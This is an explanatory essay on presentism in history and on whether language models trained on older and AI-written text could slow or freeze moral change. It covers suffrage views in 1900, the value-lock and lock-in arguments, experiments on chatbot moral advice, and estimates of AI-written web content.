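Historians have argued for decades about how far present values should influence their work. In 1931, Herbert Butterfield attacked British historians who praised successful revolutions and told a story of progress that glorified the present. In 2002, Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, argued in its magazine, Perspectives on History, that interpreting the past through present concerns usually leads us to feel morally superior. Hunt thought that much of what makes earlier people interesting is how they differed from us. She rejected complete relativism and did not want historians to stop noticing that David Hume was a racist, but later generations will have the same advantage over us that we have over Hume.

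Twenty years later, another president of the association, James Sweet, wrote in Perspectives on History (2022) that history written in terms of present-day social justice often ignores the values people held in their own times. One of his examples was *The Woman King*, a then-forthcoming film that seemed to show the female warriors of Dahomey, a West African kingdom, fighting the European slave trade, which they in fact promoted. A viewer who admires the warriors for opposing the trade will misunderstand why Dahomey took part in it.

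The column angered many historians, and Sweet apologised for the harm it had caused. In a reply in Perspectives on History (2022), Priya Satia pointed out that Sweet had not named any historian who ignored the values of the past. Satia's deeper objection was that the past looks more foreign than it was if we listen only to the powerful. Indian rebels denounced British racism in 1857, so a historian who writes about that racism is not bringing in a concern from the 2020s. A writer on Patheos made the same point about theologians who defended slavery, arguing that the standard that condemns them was "contemporary to their own, namely that of the enslaved".

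The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A historian explaining why a parliament passed a law needs the reasons its supporters had, however bad they were, while a historian judging the law can also draw on people who opposed it at the time. If the surviving records come mostly from the law's supporters, refusing to judge favors their side, because their outlook is then treated as "the values of the time". This is a particular danger for a language model, which learns about a period from whatever text survives.

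Armitage counts at least five meanings of presentism and defends some of them. For instance, historians can hardly avoid choosing questions that matter to people now, but they can still answer those questions with evidence from the period.

### An example: women's suffrage in 1900

A model asked what people thought about women's suffrage in 1900 might answer that people then believed a woman's place was in the home. This answer presents one view as everybody's and leaves out the places where women could already vote, including New Zealand and four American states. A better answer would name a country and identify who held each view. For the United States, it might include these.

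| View | Some of the people who held it |
|---|---|
| Women should vote because they have the same rights as men | Many suffragists, including Mary Church Terrell, a leader of Black women's organisations |
| Women should vote to protect families from alcohol | The Woman's Christian Temperance Union |
| White women should vote to strengthen white rule | Some white suffragists, especially in the South |
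| Women should not vote, because politics would distract them from their own work | Anti-suffrage associations led by women, such as the one founded in Massachusetts in 1895 |

The answer should also indicate how common these views were, as far as anyone can tell. Votes give some indication. Men in Colorado approved women's suffrage in 1893, while men in Massachusetts rejected it by about two to one in an advisory vote in 1895. Women could also vote in the Massachusetts poll, and nearly all who did were in favour, but the great majority did not vote. The answer should say that the opinions of these non-voters are uncertain, as are those of many farm workers and domestic servants who left no written record.

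A presentist answer most easily omits the third view in the table. A model that portrays suffragists as modern egalitarians would leave out those who wanted the vote for white women only, and could not explain why Black suffragists had to fight prejudice within the movement as well as outside it. Like the film about Dahomey, this portrayal would make the past look better than it was.

If the user wants the model's own view, the model can give it in a separate sentence: "Women had as strong a claim to the vote as men, and those who denied it to them were wrong." The model can add that suffragists said so at the time, which shows that the standard is not only a modern one. A simple check is to delete this judgment and reread the rest. If the remaining description still calls one side "enlightened" or "backward", it also contains a judgment. The description should also give the opponents' reasons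 in a form they would have recognised as their own.

A researcher could test the portrayal further by asking the model to write a paragraph as each of several people in 1900, such as a temperance organiser in Colorado and a member of the Massachusetts anti-suffrage association, and comparing the results with real speeches and pamphlets. Giving only the year is unlikely to be enough, since this often did little to improve models' estimates of survey answers. If the organiser and the anti-suffragist reach opposite conclusions but both talk mainly about propriety and a woman's sacred duty, the model has probably given them the same stock voice.

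## Judging whether the bias freezes moral change or only delays it

A model's picture of 1900 affects what people believe about history, but its own moral outlook might also affect how morals change from now on. For models to freeze moral change and not only lag behind it, three conditions would have to hold together:

- The model's outlook stays put from one release to the next.
- The model influences what people believe.
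- Those people's views, or the model's own text, go into the training of later models.

A model that meets only the first condition is out of date, but people can still change their minds without it. The measured lags of a few years and the slight tilt towards self-expression in most of the models tested don't suggest an outlook stuck in one year. But those measurements covered only models from 2026, not a long series of releases.

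### The value-lock argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models preserves older, less inclusive ways of understanding people. They reasoned that social movements change norms partly by changing language, giving new names and framings to things most people had taken for granted.

Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, and covered them sooner after they happened. They also created and updated articles about earlier shootings, connecting separate events into one story. A model trained on the older articles would tend to treat the same shootings as unrelated.

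New framings can also be outweighed by the much larger amount of older text, and movements with little media coverage may be missing from the corpus entirely. Bender and colleagues point out that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones, so even a newly trained model may learn a distorted version of a movement.

They also thought that companies probably could not afford to retrain large models often enough to keep up with moral change. That part of the argument now looks weak. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten months after Opus 4.5, and its cutoff is 13 months later than Opus 4.5's.

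Bender and colleagues went on to describe a loop in which people publish text that a model wrote, the text reinforces readers' stereotypes, and developers train later models on it. They did not measure how strong this loop is. They also assumed that the older outlook is the less inclusive one, but the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations is an exception.

### How users and a model could mislead each other

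Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put the loop into mathematical form. They imagine N agents, made up of one language model and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity, μ. In each round:

1. Every user measures μ with some random error and adds the result to their own evidence.
2. The model combines the users' current beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁.
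3. The model tells every user its combined belief, and they add it to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂.

A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The users don't talk to each other.

Users treat the model's belief as independent evidence, although it includes what they told it earlier. Suppose a user measures a tower at 52 metres and tells the model. The model's next estimate moves slightly towards 52. The user takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident, and the model then learns from that greater confidence. The same measurement has now counted twice, and it will count again in later rounds.

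Whether this matters depends on how much confidence survives a round trip. One unit of a user's confidence adds λ₁ units to the model's, and the model passes λ₂ times that amount to each of the N − 1 users. The round trip therefore turns one unit into (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, and the threshold is:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, the recycled confidence fades and the users' beliefs approach the truth. Above it, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows at a steady rate, so new measurements count for less and less, and the group settles on a value that depends on its early errors.

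With 101 agents, N − 1 is 100, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Lock-in therefore follows if the model and its users each give the other a weight above 0.1. At weights of 0.2, every round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by four. At 0.05, it shrinks to a quarter. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations just above the threshold, at 1.1, and the group settled on a wrong value every time. (Their theorem as printed refers to the users' private averages, which would reach the truth anyway. The proof concerns the beliefs users hold after hearing from the model.)

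The theorem shows that the group will almost certainly not be exactly right, but not how wrong it will be. If 100 users make independent errors, the average of their first measurements has an error a tenth as large as one person's, so the group might settle close to the truth. Averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as when a whole society shares a prejudice.

For a model with a million users, weights of just over 0.001 would meet the formula's threshold, which seems to make lock-in almost certain. But Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the model averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ becomes 1 ÷ (N − 1), and the left side of the threshold formula reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the model more than themselves, however many users there are.

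### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 users and the authority they all consulted. The starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a second cancer diagnosis.

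In each round, the authority read the users' beliefs and gave each user an answer, and the users updated their beliefs. Another model scored every belief from 0 to 1. On the topic of Ginsburg, the users began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Opinions on every topic ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

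The instructions made such an outcome likely. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and the users were told that it had expertise. The users had to take an unambiguous stance and could not call the issue complex. No new facts or arguments were introduced. Repeated copying from a fixed pool tends to reduce variety even if the copier picks at random, so comparing the results with those from random picks would show how much the language model itself contributed.

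Real people respond less uniformly to a group's views. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 participants each judged two moral dilemmas, and most then saw a summary of how divided or how certain other people were. Among those who saw a summary, between 10.6% and 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that participants changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The summaries also strengthened other judgments.

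### What changed in real conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, which cover about a year of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of nested clusters, and marked the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied the users' concepts were:

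diversity = 1 − ln(average of T ÷ S) ÷ ln T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and S is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a random pair. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair falls within a cluster of 1,000, the diversity is 0.5. Diversity is 1 if the concepts in every pair are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have gradually found more varied uses for the models.

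The results for model updates were more consistent. If new versions reinforce what earlier users said, diversity should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when one version replaces another. On the main measure, it did so after all three updates the researchers could test. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant drop, and one showed an increase. Among the heaviest users, with other factors held constant, all six measures dropped after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant.

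These measures count only the subjects people raise, so the diversity score would stay the same if every user who asked about abortion changed from opposing it to supporting it. A new version might also attract different questions because it is better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

### If nobody can measure the moral truth

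The hypothesis is about false beliefs, so it applies only to questions that have a true answer. Moral questions may have true answers, but nobody can measure whether a wife should take a job the way they can measure a tower. The simulated topics don't solve this problem, because three of the four concern recent American politics.

Some of the theory survives without μ. The rule for how confident people become doesn't include it:

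new confidence = own evidence + weight × confidence heard from others

Recycled agreement would therefore still make people more certain of their moral views. Above the threshold, users who started with different values would still end up with nearly the same view, because the model's answers would outweigh their own thinking. But the theory could no longer show that this shared view is false, or that people below the threshold will find the right one.

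New evidence carries less and less weight, which is the effect that matters most for moral change. Suppose a woman explains to a neighbour why her job matters to her, and the neighbour counts this as one unit of evidence. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, ten round trips multiply the recycled confidence about a million times. An account that could have changed the neighbour's mind at the start would then have almost no effect.

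Real people don't add up confidence as mechanically as the users in the theory do. Those users also cannot organise, coin a new term or stop trusting a model that contradicts their own experience. The theory describes one way that moral change could freeze, but it leaves out social movements, so it can't show that they would fail.

### Whether models change users' moral views

People follow moral advice from chatbots, at least in the short term. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Among those who first read ChatGPT's argument for pushing the stranger, 70% said yes, compared with 27% of those who read its argument against. Removing the reasons and leaving only the advice made no significant difference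 (77% and 23%).

The same advice had a similar effect when Krügel and colleagues attributed it to a "moral advisor" without mentioning ChatGPT. So a chatbot may be no more persuasive than a person, but one model can give the same advice to millions. ChatGPT gave the advice in December 2022 and soon stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

The effect of a conversation can also last for weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below five and lower those above five. Where it argued for stricter judgment, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants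 had not discussed in moral terms barely changed.

When people repeat a rating, extreme scores tend to move towards the middle, which is also where the chatbot was pushing them. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation. But they instructed the chatbot to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's ordinary outlook would influence anyone.

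Suggestions that appear while someone writes are closer to everyday use. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that, in two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's stated attitudes moved towards those of a biased autocomplete tool. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that the shift occurred even when the researchers had warned people about the bias.

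*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested a non-moral judgement by asking people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. When an AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

Together, these experiments make the second condition for freezing plausible. But none of them followed people who used an ordinary assistant for years, or tested whether an outdated model held back a change of view already under way.

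### How much AI-written text returns

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend heavily on which pages the researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* both use samples from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of newly published websites from the Internet Archive. The analytics firm Graphite counted only articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

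| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | About half, counting only mainly AI-written ones |

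Only 10% to 15% of pages carried a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's description of the method, so the second row covers few pages. The 24% estimate leaves out pages with very little text and corrects for errors by AI detectors, which may explain much of the difference from the 10% estimate. The same study found that the AI share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

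These figures don't show how much of a model's moral outlook comes from earlier models. The share was 27.5% among the least connected sites and 11.6% among the most connected. The least connected sites include a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor, whose pages are unlikely to discuss moral questions such as marriage. Some of the text also comes from people who used AI to edit writing that expressed their own opinions.

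Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar in meaning to each other than other pages were, so new moral ideas may be rarer in them. They expect little effect on post-training, because it mostly uses newly generated data. But earlier models often write or score that data, so old judgments can also reach new models through post-training.

### When the loop slows change and when it stops it

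A simple calculation shows how strong the loop would have to be to freeze moral change. Suppose public approval of some practice would rise by 2 points between releases if models had no influence. Suppose also that people close a tenth of the gap between their views and the model's between releases. Each new model learns partly from text that repeats the previous model's outlook and partly from people's current views. The figures show where this process settles.

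| Share of training text that repeats the previous model's outlook | Model trails the public by | Approval rises per release by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 9.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 100% | 20 points | 0 points |

In this example, a model that gets a quarter of its moral outlook from its predecessor hardly slows change. Even when that share is 90%, approval rises at about half its normal rate. Change stops only when models learn nothing from people's current views, and by then the public has moved 20 points beyond the model.

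The result depends on people continuing to push for change as strongly. If they began to rely on models for moral arguments and wrote fewer of their own, the 2 points could shrink towards zero, and change could stop even if models still learned from people. Researchers would need to track how often new moral arguments and terms appear and whether people or models wrote them first, because counting AI-written pages doesn't measure this.

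### What works against freezing

Frequent retraining shortens the delay because opinion moves less between releases. But it doesn't break the feedback loop, since each round of training also includes text written by earlier models. New text helps only to the extent that the people writing it formed their views independently of the models.

Competing models can weaken the loop by dividing the users. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, 100 users who share one model at weights of 0.15 are above the threshold, at 2.25. If they split equally among five separate models, each group is at 0.45, below the threshold. With weights of 0.3, even these smaller groups would be above it, at 1.8, and each could lock in a different view. Real models are less separate because many train on the same web pages, including pages that competing models generated.

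Deliberate revision of a model's principles also makes a permanent freeze less likely, though a few people at each company decide what to revise.

Users who argue back give less weight to the model. Even in Krügel and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of participants rejected ChatGPT's advice. Users' objections can influence later models only if the users publish them or developers train on the conversations. A developer who collects objections but rewards answers that most users like may still train the model to drop the minority's view.

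Feedback between people and AI can also undermine itself rather than entrench the values it starts with. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which some people use an AI that restricts their own actions, so that others can rely on them to cooperate. This gives selfish people a material advantage, and they become more common until nobody uses the AI. The model covers AI that restricts behaviour, not chatbots that express opinions.

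### What successive releases would show

Evidence that moral change itself had frozen would have to include people's survey responses levelling off along with the models' answers, especially among people who use models heavily.

The invented example below includes a reversal in public opinion, which helps distinguish frozen, lagging, mixed and ahead models. Public approval is 50%, 60%, 70% and 60% at four successive releases, then 50% in the next survey. The table shows each model's approval rate across many related cases. The lagging model matches public opinion from one release earlier, and the ahead model matches public opinion from one release later. The mixed model gives equal weight to current opinion and to an era when approval was 20%.

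| Outlook | First release | Second | Third | Fourth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The answers follow public opinion, even late |
| Lagging | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | The answers never move, or turn when the public does |
| Mixed | 35% | 40% | 45% | 40% | Answers on many different subjects all fit the same year |
| Ahead | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% | Later surveys don't move towards the answers |
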